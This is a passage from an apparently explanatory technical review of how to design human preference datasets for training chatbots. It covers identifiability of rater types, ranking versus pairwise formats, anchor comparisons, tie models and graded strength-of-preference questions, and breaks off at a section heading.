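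When each type can have any reward for each response, rankings of three responses are not always enough to identify the types. Suppose everyone finds B and C equally good but raters disagree about A. In one population, half the raters put A first 80% of the time and the other half put it first 20% of the time. In another, 67% of raters put A first 69% of the time and the other 33% put it first 10% of the time. If raters rank all three responses, A comes first in 50% of rankings, second in 22% and third in 28%, in both populations. Because B and C are interchangeable, every ranking then has the same probability in both populations, and collecting more rankings would not help distinguish them.

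This is an instance of a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. They prove that a mixture of k types over m responses is not identifiable if

m ≤ 2k − 1.

The proof uses populations that disagree about only one response. All the information is then in that response's position, and m possible positions give m − 1 independent equations. The unknowns are the k types' rewards for the response and k − 1 population shares, 2k − 1 in total, so m must be at least 2k for there to be enough equations. The same counting applies to repeating a single question, where each rater had to answer at least 2k − 1 times.

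Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of four responses are always enough to identify a mixture of two types. For more types, they prove only that the mixture is generically identifiable, meaning identifiable for almost all parameter values. The proof covers mixtures with m ≥ 6 responses and k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types, so eight responses are enough for six types and ten are enough for 24. A mixture can therefore satisfy m ≤ 2k − 1 and still be generically identifiable.

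The paper applies the result to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which sorted voters into four blocs from their rankings of five candidates. Five candidates are fewer than the eight needed to identify four types, and also too few for the generic result, so a different set of blocs might fit the rankings equally well.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extended the theory to incomplete rankings. The table shows its results for two types and a collection of at least four responses.

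| Answers in the dataset | Are all two-type mixtures identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Rankings of three responses | No |
| Favourites from menus of two and three | No |
| The top two from the whole collection | No |
| Rankings of four responses | Yes |
| Favourites from menus of two, three and four | Yes |
| The top two from the whole collection, plus pairwise comparisons | Yes |
| The top three from the whole collection | Yes |

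### Four responses and two linked pairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, illustrate the limit with two equally common types who rank four responses:

| Population | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C |
| Alternative | A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D |

Having raters rank three of the responses at a time does not distinguish the two populations. In both populations, half of the raters shown A, B and C answer A ≻ B ≻ C and half answer B ≻ A ≻ C. When shown A, C and D, half answer A ≻ C ≻ D and half answer A ≻ D ≻ C. The populations also match on the other two menus of three. A ranking of all four responses distinguishes them, because nobody in the alternative population would answer A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D.

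The populations differ only in whether raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, as in the original population, or D to C, as in the alternative. A menu of three cannot contain all four responses, but two linked pairs can. The developer could ask each rater to compare A with B and then C with D, using a rater identifier to link the answers. These two comparisons can distinguish the populations without a four-way ranking.

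The three-way rankings match exactly only because raters of each type always give the same ranking. If raters followed the Plackett–Luce model, with a difference of 2 between the rewards of neighbouring responses, 44% of the original population would answer A ≻ B ≻ C, compared with 49% of the alternative one. Randomness in raters' answers can help to identify a mixture because it reveals how far apart the rewards are. Relying on this would be risky, since the analyst would have to know exactly what form the randomness takes.

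### Why three options are enough in a linear model

The three-option theorem allows any number of types, whereas under the rank-length limit, three-way rankings can fail with only two types. The results differ because, as in the two-comparison theorem, a linear model applies the same weights to every response, so the developer can write new responses that reveal which preferences occur together.

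Suppose A is blunter than B, and C is longer than D, with no other difference within either pair. In the original population, some raters like blunt, long responses and the others like gentle, short ones. In the alternative population, some raters like blunt, short responses and the others like gentle, long ones. The developer can test which population the raters come from with a new menu containing a long, blunt response, an average one and a short, gentle one.

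If all the weights are +1 or −1, and the features are +1, 0 or −1, each rater in the original population has rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for the three responses, or the reverse. Together, these raters choose the responses 44%, 12% and 44% of the time. In the alternative population, each rater's preferences about bluntness and length cancel out, so each response is chosen 33% of the time. One choice per rater from three responses is therefore enough to distinguish the populations, even without rater identifiers.

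This works only if the features capture what raters care about, and if a rater who prefers C to D because C is longer also prefers longer responses when they are blunt. An analyst who doubts either assumption can use longer rankings or linked judgements, which provide information about how a rater's preferences are related without relying on the linear model.

### Adding generated responses to a ranking

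Many existing datasets contain only pairs or short rankings. Li and colleagues try to overcome this by having a chatbot generate further responses after raters have finished. Their algorithm, MoPLEx, places these at the bottom of each ranking without ordering them. If a rater preferred A to B and the algorithm adds G and H, the probability for a given type becomes

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(G)) + exp(r(H))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(G)) + exp(r(H))].

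MoPLEx then fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models with an EM algorithm like the one in EM-DPO. To save computation, it calculates exact scores for only a few responses and approximates the rest.

The method assumes that every type would rank the generated responses below the original ones. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the generated responses with models trained on each of four quality criteria. More than 81% scored below the original responses, and none reached the top two. Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. An exception is especially harmful when only one type would rank a generated response above an original one, because the algorithm would then hide a disagreement that it is meant to detect.

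According to one theorem, adding at least k generated responses makes a mixture of k types identifiable, provided that the generated responses have different scores. But the proof uses the probability of every partial ranking, including those with a generated response at the top. Such rankings never occur in the extended dataset, because nobody judged the generated responses and the algorithm always puts them last. If two populations produce the same original rankings, they also produce the same extended rankings, so the extra responses don't help distinguish them. Any new information comes from the assumption that the generated responses are worse. To get the theorem's benefit, the developer would have to show raters the larger set of responses and ask for their top few.

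One test of MoPLEx used rankings of four responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and treated the dataset's four quality criteria as preference types. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the correct criterion, while three methods based on mixtures of Bradley–Terry models assigned about 27% correctly, barely better than guessing. On Persona, a dataset of pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, MoPLEx assigned 57.1% correctly and the other methods 18–20%.

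Li and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see how much each contributed to predicting rankings on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Accuracy on pairs of responses |
|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| MoPLEx, with rankings split into pairs | 71.6% |
| MoPLEx, without generated responses | 70.7% |
| MoPLEx, with one type instead of four | 65.5% |
| Best earlier mixture method | 60.6% |

Generated responses added 4.3 points and keeping rankings whole added 3.4. Both gains are uncertain because there were only three training runs and their results varied by two or three points. Even without generated responses, MoPLEx scored about 10 points higher than the best earlier mixture method, so most of its advantage must come from something else in the implementation.

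Another simulation had up to four types, each ranking responses by a different score. When there were three or four types, the algorithm assigned pairs to types almost at random, even after training on 100,000 pairs. Longer rankings gave much better results, partly because each one contains more information about which type produced it, which is a separate matter from identifiability. If three types rank by unrelated scores, an analyst who already knew all the scores could assign only 58% of pairs to the correct type, because different types often agree about a pair. The analyst could correctly assign 84% of rankings of three responses and 96% of rankings of four.

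### Best only, best and worst, or a full ranking

Once raters have read a menu, the designer can ask them for more than their favourite response. The table shows how many different answers each question allows and, in brackets, how many pairwise preferences one answer reveals.

| Size of menu | Best only | Best and worst | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (2 of 3 pairs) | 6 (3 of 3) | 6 (3 of 3) |
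| 4 | 4 (3 of 6) | 12 (5 of 6) | 24 (6 of 6) |
| 5 | 5 (4 of 10) | 20 (7 of 10) | 120 (10 of 10) |

With three responses, naming the best and the worst gives a full ranking. In the split population, 77% of rankings have Y in the middle, compared with 33% in the indifferent one. Detecting this difference takes about 5 raters, a quarter of the number needed when raters name only a favourite. With weights of +0.5 and −0.5, a full ranking reduces the number of raters needed from about 1,300 to about 325. Naming the worst response helps because raters with strong preferences also avoid putting Y last.

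Asking raters for the best and worst of four responses can separate the two populations in Li and colleagues' example. Raters who put A first put D last in the original population and C last in the alternative one. Asking only for their favourite of the four would not separate the populations, since half the raters choose A and half choose B in both.

This advantage depends on raters taking as much care over the later answers as over the first. Raters also have 50% more text to read and keep in mind with a menu of three than with a pair. Constantinos Daskalakis, one of the researchers behind the best-of-three result, explains in MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* that pairwise comparisons are common partly because comparing two things is much easier than giving each a precise score.

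Pairs do not necessarily take less reading time, however. To detect the split between weights of +0.5 and −0.5, about 1,100 raters would have to judge two pairs each, reading about 4,400 responses in total. They would read about 3,900 responses if the task were to choose a favourite from three, and about 1,000 if it were to rank all three. If raters rank carefully, most of the benefit of a larger menu comes from asking for the ranking.

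### Are lower ranks less reliable?

Econometricians have long suspected that people take less care over the lower part of a ranking. The Plackett–Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered logit, assumes that the same rewards determine every stage of the ranking. If raters pay less attention after choosing a favourite, reward differences will appear smaller at later stages.

*Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) deals with this by allowing the randomness to increase from one rank to the next. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) describes two alternatives. Chapman and Staelin drop everything below a certain rank, while Allison and Christakis estimate separate effects for the top four choices and the later ones. Dropping lower ranks is simple, but it can remove the information that separates types, such as the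 order of C and D in the four-response example.

Yan and Yoo show in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that estimates can change from rank to rank when the analyst makes a wrong assumption about the random part of rewards. Such changes therefore do not prove that raters were careless.

Hidden types can also make the estimated weight smaller for second choices than for first choices. Suppose half the raters give bluntness a weight of +2, half are indifferent to it, and everyone follows the Plackett–Luce model at every stage. An analyst who assumed a single type would estimate a weight of 0.69 from first choices and 0.57 from second choices. Second choices are most informative when X and Z are left, which happens only when a rater has put Y first, and about three-quarters of those raters are indifferent. The analyst might wrongly conclude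 that raters had stopped concentrating.

The analyst should therefore compare the ranks again after allowing for types. If lower ranks still look noisier, the analyst can reasonably fit a separate noise level for each stage. The designer can also ask some raters to compare only their two lowest-ranked responses again after a delay. Frequent reversals would suggest that the raters had mostly guessed at those ranks, though they could also mean that the raters find the two responses about equally good.

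### Splitting rankings into pairs

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings into pairwise labels so that they can use standard training methods. The pairs from one ranking are not independent. As Zhao and Xia point out, if a rater ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it follows that X ranks above Z. An analyst who counted the X–Z pair as separate evidence would overestimate the precision of the results.

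Suppose an analyst splits rankings of m responses into pairs and estimates a weight from them, treating the pairs as independent. If raters are close to indifferent, the weight's true standard error is √((m + 1)/3) times the calculated one. It is 15% larger for rankings of three responses, 29% larger for four and 83% larger for nine. Grouping the pairs by ranking when calculating standard errors corrects this.

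Losing track of which pairs came from the same ranking is a more serious problem. In the split population, 38% of raters answer X ≻ Y ≻ Z and another 38% answer Z ≻ Y ≻ X, which makes the division obvious. Once the rankings are converted to unlinked pairs, each response again wins half of its comparisons, just as in the indifferent population. A developer who needs pairs for training can avoid this loss by giving all the pairs from one ranking the same identifier and saving the original menu.

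## Comparisons that every rater sees

An identifier lets an analyst group each rater's answers, but it is not enough to compare two raters who never judged the same responses. Suppose one rater compares comments on poems and chooses the blunter comment 73% of the time, while another compares comments on essays and chooses the blunter one 50% of the time. The first rater may like bluntness more, or the blunter comments on the poems may have contained better advice.

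### Telling raters from items

Suppose the log-odds that rater i chooses the blunter comment in pair j are

a_i + b_j,

where a_i is the rater's taste for bluntness and b_j is whatever else favours the blunter comment in that pair. The first rater's answers fit a = 1 and b = 0, but they fit a = 0 and b = 1 equally well. Showing her more pairs that nobody else sees would not help, because the analyst could still raise her a and lower the b of all her pairs by the same amount without changing any probability.

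The linear model from earlier sections assumes that b depends only on other measured features, such as length. This assumption let Ge and colleagues identify a distribution of weights without any overlap between raters. But if the features do not capture the quality of the advice, the model will wrongly attribute the effect of that quality to the rater's taste.

A shared comparison, or anchor, removes the need for this assumption. When both raters judge the same pair, b is the same for both, so any difference in their choice probabilities must come from a.

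Exam boards use the same idea to link different versions of a test. Suppose two classes sit different maths exams and average 70% and 60%. The first class may be better at maths, or its exam may have been easier. If ten questions appear in both exams and both classes average 65% on them, the classes are probably about equally good and the first exam was easier.

The parallel is limited because a pupil who is good at maths will do better on most questions, whereas a rater who likes bluntness could have any opinion about length. An anchor about bluntness therefore links raters only on bluntness. If tastes also depend on the topic, as with the programmers and poets in the earlier example, an anchor about poetry may not show what a rater wants from comments on code.

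Raters do not all have to see the same pair. The Bradley–Terry survey by Fang and colleagues explains that ranking a set of items requires a chain of comparisons between any two of them. Chains can link raters too. If Ana and Ben share one pair, and Ben and Carla share another, an analyst can compare Ana with Carla through Ben. But each link adds error, and a chain of four similar links has twice the standard error of a single link.

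Random assignment can create many short chains. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. Two people whose prompts came from the same set would share about seven on average.

### Sorting raters by one answer

Suppose a developer asks everyone in the split population to compare the blunt response X with the gentle response Z, then sorts raters by their answers. About 2% of raters end up in the wrong group, compared with 12% if they compare X with the in-between response Y instead.

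The developer can then split the labels for any other pair by how each rater answered the anchor comparison. The table shows how often each group of raters would choose X over Y if the anchor were X versus Z, or Y versus Z.

| How the analyst splits raters | Blunt group | Gentle group | Gentle group if only 10% of raters are gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true type | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| By answer to X versus Z | 87% | 13% | 23% |
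| By answer to Y versus Z | 79% | 21% | 54% |

Misclassification makes the groups look more alike than the types are. When the types are equally common and the anchor misplaces a fraction ε of each, the difference between the groups is 1 − 2ε times the difference between the types. With Y versus Z as the anchor, the gap falls from 76 points to 58, and an analyst would estimate weights of about ±1.3 instead of ±2.

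The bias is worse when a type is rare. If only 10% of raters are gentle, more than half of those who choose Z over Y are blunt raters who happened to give an atypical answer, so this supposedly gentle group appears to prefer the blunt response.

An analyst who knows ε can correct the bias. When the types are equally common, dividing the 58-point gap by 1 − 2ε gives the true gap of 76 points. The analyst can estimate ε by using a second anchor with the same error rate, since the two answers disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

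More generally, three answers from each rater, two to anchors and one to another comparison, are enough to identify two types for almost all parameter values under the result by Allman and colleagues. The third comparison can differ between raters. The types' shares and the anchors' error rates stay the same whichever comparison comes third, so each new one adds only two unknowns, one choice probability for each type. Identifying the types this way does not require a reward model with the right features.

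Comparing groups of raters on a single pair requires enough labels for that pair. With ten raters, five in each group, the difference between the groups' choice rates has a standard error of 20 to 30 percentage points. An analyst could detect only a large difference on a single pair, but could detect smaller ones by pooling many similar pairs.

The correction also assumes that errors on the anchor are unrelated to errors on other questions. Raters who always click the left-hand response could break this assumption unless the designer randomises the display order. Indifferent raters are another problem, because a single anchor puts half of them in each group. Two anchors help, because an indifferent rater gives conflicting answers half the time.

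### When every type labels every pair

A more ambitious form of overlap is the design by Shirali and colleagues from an earlier section, in which one rater of each type judges every pair. The unanimous answers reveal the average reward difference d̄ between A and B: if there are k equally common types and all of them agree, A beats B with probability σ(k × d̄). This leads to a simple change to DPO. For each unanimous pair, the loss is

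−log σ(k × h),

where h is the reward difference in favour of the unanimous choice, as implied by the chatbot's probabilities. If the types disagree, the loss is zero. With only one type, this is ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues prove in their Proposition 6.1 that minimising this loss gives a consistent estimate of the best chatbot for the average reward.

In one example, the first of three types gives long summaries a reward of 4 and medium ones 1, while the other two give long summaries 0 and medium ones 1. The average difference is one-third of a point in favour of long summaries, but medium ones win 50.3% of ordinary comparisons because two types mildly prefer them. When all three types agree, long summaries win 73% of the time, which is σ(3 × 1/3). However, the types agree in only 9% of comparisons, so it takes about 32 labels to get one usable comparison.

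Strong disagreement increases the waste. When the two types in the split population compare X with Z, they agree only 3.5% of the time.

With more than three types, no consistent loss can learn from the disagreements if the loss depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the new and original chatbots give them (Theorem 6.2). Each pattern of answers pushes the estimated average reward difference up or down. The loss is consistent only if these pushes balance at the true average, whatever each type prefers.

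The proof considers populations in which some types almost always choose A, others almost always choose B, and two remaining types choose A with probabilities p and q. The strong preferences cancel out, and every pattern that occurs with appreciable probability contains a disagreement. The pushes then balance only if

g × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) = 0,

where g is the push from one of these patterns. This has to hold even when neither p nor q is one half, so g must be zero. The disagreements therefore cannot affect training.

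The disagreements are still useful for training a separate reward model for each type, the alternative mentioned earlier. Shirali and colleagues suggest relabeling a preference dataset with the average of these models and then training with ordinary DPO.

In their HH-RLHF experiment with three simulated types, the researchers also trained a chatbot directly by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 160,800 pairs. The table shows agreement with the true average reward on test pairs, including the earlier figures for reward models.

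| Training data | Reward model | Chatbot trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| One unanimous label per pair | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Direct training improved in all five runs, by 1.0 to 8.7 points. But the comparison was unequal, because for each pair the researchers drew new answers from all three types until all three agreed, which takes at least three labels and often many more. Unanimous labels are also less noisy, which would help even if all raters had the same preferences. Part of the gain could therefore come from extra labelling rather than from information about types. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of labels.

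Real raters' types are also unknown. A developer could use anchors to assign raters to types, but errors in the assignment would bias the estimated average. In the earlier example with reward differences of +1 and −3, the true average is −1. If an anchor assigns 2% of the raters of each type to the wrong type, the estimate is −0.90, and at 12% it is −0.65.

### Fixed quality levels

Another kind of anchor is a fixed level of quality, such as "acceptable" or "good", against which raters judge each response on its own. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses two such levels to estimate both how good a response is and how much opinions of it vary.

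In their Gaussian reward model, the value of a response varies from one judgement to the next according to a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every mean changes nothing, and here neither does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. Pairs alone therefore cannot determine the level or the scale.

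An analyst could fix the level and scale by convention for a single set of responses, for instance by giving one response a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But raters never compare responses to different prompts, so the level and scale could differ for every prompt. The reward model can connect prompts only through the assumption that similar text has similar values. Fixed quality levels provide a common reference point if they mean the same thing for every prompt.

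Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good", and let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of the shares of judgements that put a response above each. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. Raters call the blunt response X at least acceptable in 69% of judgements and good in 31%, which gives normal scores of 0.5 and −0.5. For the in-between response Y, the figures are 93% and 7%, with scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The solutions are:

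- **X:** s = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and r = 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- **Y:** s = 1 / (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.33 and r = 0 + 0.33 × 1.5 = 0.5.

X and Y have the same average value, and each would win half of the comparisons between them, but opinions of X vary three times as much. A cautious developer would choose Y. The calculation does not need rater identifiers, but without them it cannot separate lasting disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater, or show whether the people who like X are the ones who dislike Z.

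Fang and colleagues also prove an error bound for estimating r and s together. The smaller dataset, whether pairs or quality labels, limits the accuracy, so more pairs cannot make up for too few quality labels.

Most existing preference datasets lack such labels, so the researchers generated them with AI. They scored each response with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges, and set the two thresholds at quantiles of the scores. They then trained reward models on four datasets in which several judges had compared the same pairs. With MultiPref and labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the anchored model reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model and 73.2% for a Gaussian model without anchors. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, the anchored model reached 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry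 model's 59.3%.

These results do not isolate the benefit of fixing the level and scale, because the AI labels also added new opinions about which responses were good, and those alone could raise accuracy. The estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors, and the anchors weakened that correlation, which does bear on the spread.

Human raters would add another difficulty, because they may set different thresholds for labels such as "acceptable" and "good". If raters' thresholds shift up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated spread for Y rises from 0.33 to 0.60, even though opinions of Y have not changed. The estimate of Y's average value stays correct as long as the shifts average zero.

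Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect of response format with human experts. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. The five experts assigned to each category all scored the same 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared the same 612 pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Since the experts and paintings were the same, the gap must come from the format or from how the researchers turned the answers into rankings. Differences in how experts use the scale are a likely cause.

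The researchers therefore used comparisons to order the paintings and fixed the scale using paintings that the experts had scored similarly as anchors. Two statistical methods gave results that differed by 0.157 points on average with the anchors, compared with 0.282 without them. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the anchors pull both methods towards the same scores.

To fix a scale, a designer should show every rater a few reference responses of widely agreed quality, which help estimate how lenient each rater is. Pairs that raters disagree about are better anchors for finding preference types, and a dataset can include both kinds of anchor. A "both bad" button is another way to collect absolute judgements.

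### Overlap in the Community Alignment dataset

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one rater. Zhang and colleagues built overlap into Community Alignment by asking raters to judge responses to prepared prompts before writing their own. They prepared 1,146 prompts in English, on subjects such as writing, travel and career advice, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. This produced 2,582 sets with at least ten raters each, which the researchers say makes Community Alignment the first public dataset of general preferences with prompt-level overlap. An earlier dataset, DICES, had several raters per conversation but covered only safety.

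Among the 3,603 raters, the median rater completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. An analyst can therefore compare raters on the prepared prompts, then use their other judgements to check whether the differences carry over to new topics.

Raters overlap only on the first turn, because they wrote later prompts themselves. The prepared prompts came first, so a rater who grew tired or changed her standards would judge responses to the shared and unshared prompts differently. A designer could avoid this by scattering the shared prompts through the session. Linking raters across countries is less certain than linking them within a country, because a translated response may seem blunter or warmer than the original.

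Shared prompts separate types only if the responses differ in ways that matter to raters. Zhang and colleagues found that responses sampled independently from a model often don't differ in this way. GPT-4o judged that, in sets of four such responses to an everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. This rose to 60% when the researchers told the model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. For Community Alignment, they generated three of the first-turn responses this way and added one default response.

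In a separate experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour traditional values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred responses. When the judge chose among PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the trained model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons. When the judge chose among deliberately varied responses from a single model, the trained model won 81%. The judge's preferences were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the sets of responses it chose from.

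### Choosing anchors for unknown types

Overlap reduces the number of distinct prompts. The 2,582 overlapping sets account for at least 25,820 judgements, or 11% of Community Alignment. With one rater per prompt, the same labelling effort could have covered at least 23,000 more prompts. If the developer also trains a reward model on the shared comparisons, the developer may need to give them less weight so that a few prompts with many judgements do not dominate the training.

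It is harder to choose pairs that divide types nobody has discovered yet. A designer who expects raters to disagree about bluntness might choose X versus Z and never notice that the raters disagree more about length. If tastes for bluntness and length combine to form four types, this anchor would put two types in each group.

Zhang and colleagues began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged prepared responses, could describe a better one if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal responses to four further prompts. The researchers coded these ideal responses for the values they expressed. They then chose the topics of the shared prompts partly based on where their larger survey had found the most variation. Letting people write responses can reveal disagreements that the designer had not thought of, though the researchers acknowledge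 that they may still have missed some. Their instructions for generating the prompts also excluded politics, health and human rights, where some of the deepest divisions might lie.

A pilot can test whether candidate anchors predict how raters answer other questions, as a useful anchor must. An even split is not enough, because indifferent raters also split evenly. The designer should check the chosen anchors on new raters, because the strongest associations in a small pilot will be partly due to chance. Keeping some randomly chosen pairs among the shared comparisons would also give the designer a chance to find types that the pilot missed.

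## Ties, "neither" and strength-of-preference options

If raters must pick one of two responses, an indifferent rater has to choose arbitrarily. A tie option lets her report indifference instead, and a "strongly better" option lets other raters report how strong their preference is. But the analyst has to know what raters mean when they choose these options.

### Four answers that datasets often merge

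Suppose a rater compares two comments on the short story and doesn't pick a winner. Both comments may be perceptive, or both may misread the ending. They may make opposite claims about what publishers want, and she doesn't know which is true. Or she might find one comment slightly better but think the difference too small to mention. Each reason would give the analyst different information about the rewards.

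| Answer | Difference between rewards | Level of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Small | High |
| Equally bad | Small | Low |
| Cannot tell | Unknown | Unknown |
| Slightly better | Small, known direction | Unknown |
| Strongly better | Large, known direction | Unknown |

Analysts often discard some of these distinctions even when raters had separate buttons for them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) removes "Tie" and "Both Bad" votes from BigCodeArena, a site where people compare AI-written programs. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it also removes the evidence of which prompts every model handled badly.

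Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that ties are not noise. They distinguish ties from disagreement, since raters who all press "tie" agree that they are indifferent. They add that some options are incomparable rather than equal. A designer could test for this by slightly improving one response, such as by fixing a clumsy sentence. A rater who had found the two equal should now prefer the improved one, while a rater who had found them incomparable may still be unable to choose.

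### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for ties.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people cannot perceive small differences. A rater perceives the reward difference d = r(A) − r(B) with some random error, and calls a tie unless the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α:

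P(A ≻ B) = σ(d − α)

P(B ≻ A) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, so in his model a tie button does not change the odds between A and B. He also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. If a = exp(r(A)) and b = exp(r(B)), then

P(A ≻ B) = a / [a + b + ν√(ab)]

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / [a + b + ν√(ab)].

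The tie parameter ν controls how readily raters call a tie. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when their parameter is zero.

In Davidson's model, a tie works like a third response whose reward is the average of the other two plus log ν, where ν is the tie parameter. The in-between response Y has the average reward of X and Z. When ν is 1, raters in the split population therefore call X and Z a tie 12% of the time, as often as they chose Y from the menu of three. Both rates depend on how strong preferences are but not on their direction.

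| Population | Tie parameter | X and Y tie | X and Z tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Split | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| Split | 1.54 | 33% | 17% |

Comparing X with Y would be enough to separate the populations if the analyst knew that the tie parameter was 1, but the analyst rarely knows in advance how readily raters call ties. If the split population's parameter is 1.54, it also ties on X and Y 33% of the time, and each response wins 33% of the time in both populations.

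Comparing X with Z then shows whether raters care about bluntness. The gap in bluntness is twice as large for this pair, which lowers the tie rate to 17% if they do and leaves it at 33% if they don't. About 60 raters on each pair are enough for this difference to reach two standard errors, and the dataset needs no rater identifiers.

The same test works in the Rao–Kupper model, but tie rates fall faster than in Davidson's model. If α is 0.69, indifferent raters again tie 33% of the time, but the split population ties on X and Y only 15% of the time and on X and Z only 3%. An analyst can compare the two models on pairs with gaps of several sizes, but a tie rate that falls slowly could mean either that Davidson's model is correct or that the Rao–Kupper model is correct and some raters are indifferent.

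### One graded answer per rater

Ge and colleagues also prove a result about graded questions, which ask whether a rater strongly prefers A to B. In their linear model, the rater answers yes if

θ · q ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1, θ is again her weight vector, and q is the difference between the features of the two responses, also of length one. For almost every threshold, one such answer per rater identifies the whole distribution of weight vectors.

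On a compass with bluntness pointing north and length pointing east, a threshold of 0.5 means that a rater strongly prefers one response to another when the difference between them points within 60 degrees of her own direction. Suppose half the raters' preferences point north and half point south, so they disagree about bluntness and don't care about length. If two responses differ only in bluntness, half the raters strongly prefer the blunter one. If they differ only in length, nobody strongly prefers the longer one. These results would be reversed if raters disagreed about length instead. Ordinary comparisons can't distinguish the two populations, since both would split 50–50 on both pairs. Graded questions can, because raters with opposite weights can both answer no when asked if they strongly prefer a response.

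To estimate the second moment, the developer asks about random directions and averages qqᵀ across raters, counting each "no" as zero. With two features, this average equals

[τ√(1 − τ²) / π] × (average of θθᵀ) + a known matrix.

At a threshold of zero, the question is an ordinary comparison and the coefficient in square brackets is zero, so the answers contain no information about the second moment, the average of θθᵀ. At any threshold between 0 and 1, the coefficient is positive and the analyst can solve for this average.

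The proof repeats this step for higher moments. Each new moment appears multiplied by a coefficient, alongside terms from lower moments that the analyst has already found. For each moment, the coefficient is zero at only finitely many thresholds, so almost every threshold works.

With two features, a threshold of 0.5 is one of the exceptions. Suppose three equally common types have weight vectors that point 120 degrees apart. Every question is then within 60 degrees of exactly one type, so a third of raters always answer yes. Rotating all three types by the same angle changes each type's preferences but not the data. A threshold of 0.51 would work in principle, but the signal about the third moment would be 20 times weaker than at 0.7, so the developer would need hundreds of times as many raters. Because some thresholds have this problem, Ge and colleagues leave the sample size for graded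 questions to future work.

The theorem also requires more control over the responses than the paper's results for ordinary comparisons do, because the developer has to choose the size of the difference between responses as well as its direction. It assumes that raters answer without error, and the paper's extension to Bradley–Terry raters covers only ordinary comparisons.

### Raters who mean different things by "strongly"

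Another assumption is that all raters share the same threshold. Suppose half the raters prefer blunt comments and half have an equally strong preference for gentle ones, but the first group answers "strongly" at a threshold of 0.3 and the second only at 0.7. An analyst who assumed a threshold of 0.5 for everyone would estimate an average weight on bluntness of +0.14 instead of zero, as if 57% of raters preferred blunt comments. The overall share of "strongly" answers would not reveal the mistake, because it would be 33%, almost exactly what the analyst expected.

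Differences in thresholds do less harm if they are unrelated to preferences. If the analyst also knows how thresholds are distributed, the proof usually still works with each coefficient replaced by its average.

There is some evidence that people use strength scales very differently. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across 15 experts, although all of them could consult reference paintings for each score. Some of this variation may arise because experts in different categories judged different paintings.

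If a scale has "strongly" and "slightly" options for each response, the analyst can check an estimate by merging the two levels. This turns the answers into ordinary comparisons, which don't depend on where a rater draws the line between "slightly" and "strongly". In the example above, the merged answers would split 50–50, which contradicts the estimate of 57%.

The analyst can also avoid comparing strengths between raters. *ResponseRank* uses a signal of preference strength to sort comparisons within a group, such as one rater's answers, and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the stronger preferences. This only requires that stronger preferences tend to produce stronger signals within each group. In simulations that used response time as the signal and gave each group a different speed, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. But it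 cannot distinguish a rater with intense preferences from one who often chooses "strongly", because both may put their comparisons in the same order.

### What a "neither" option adds

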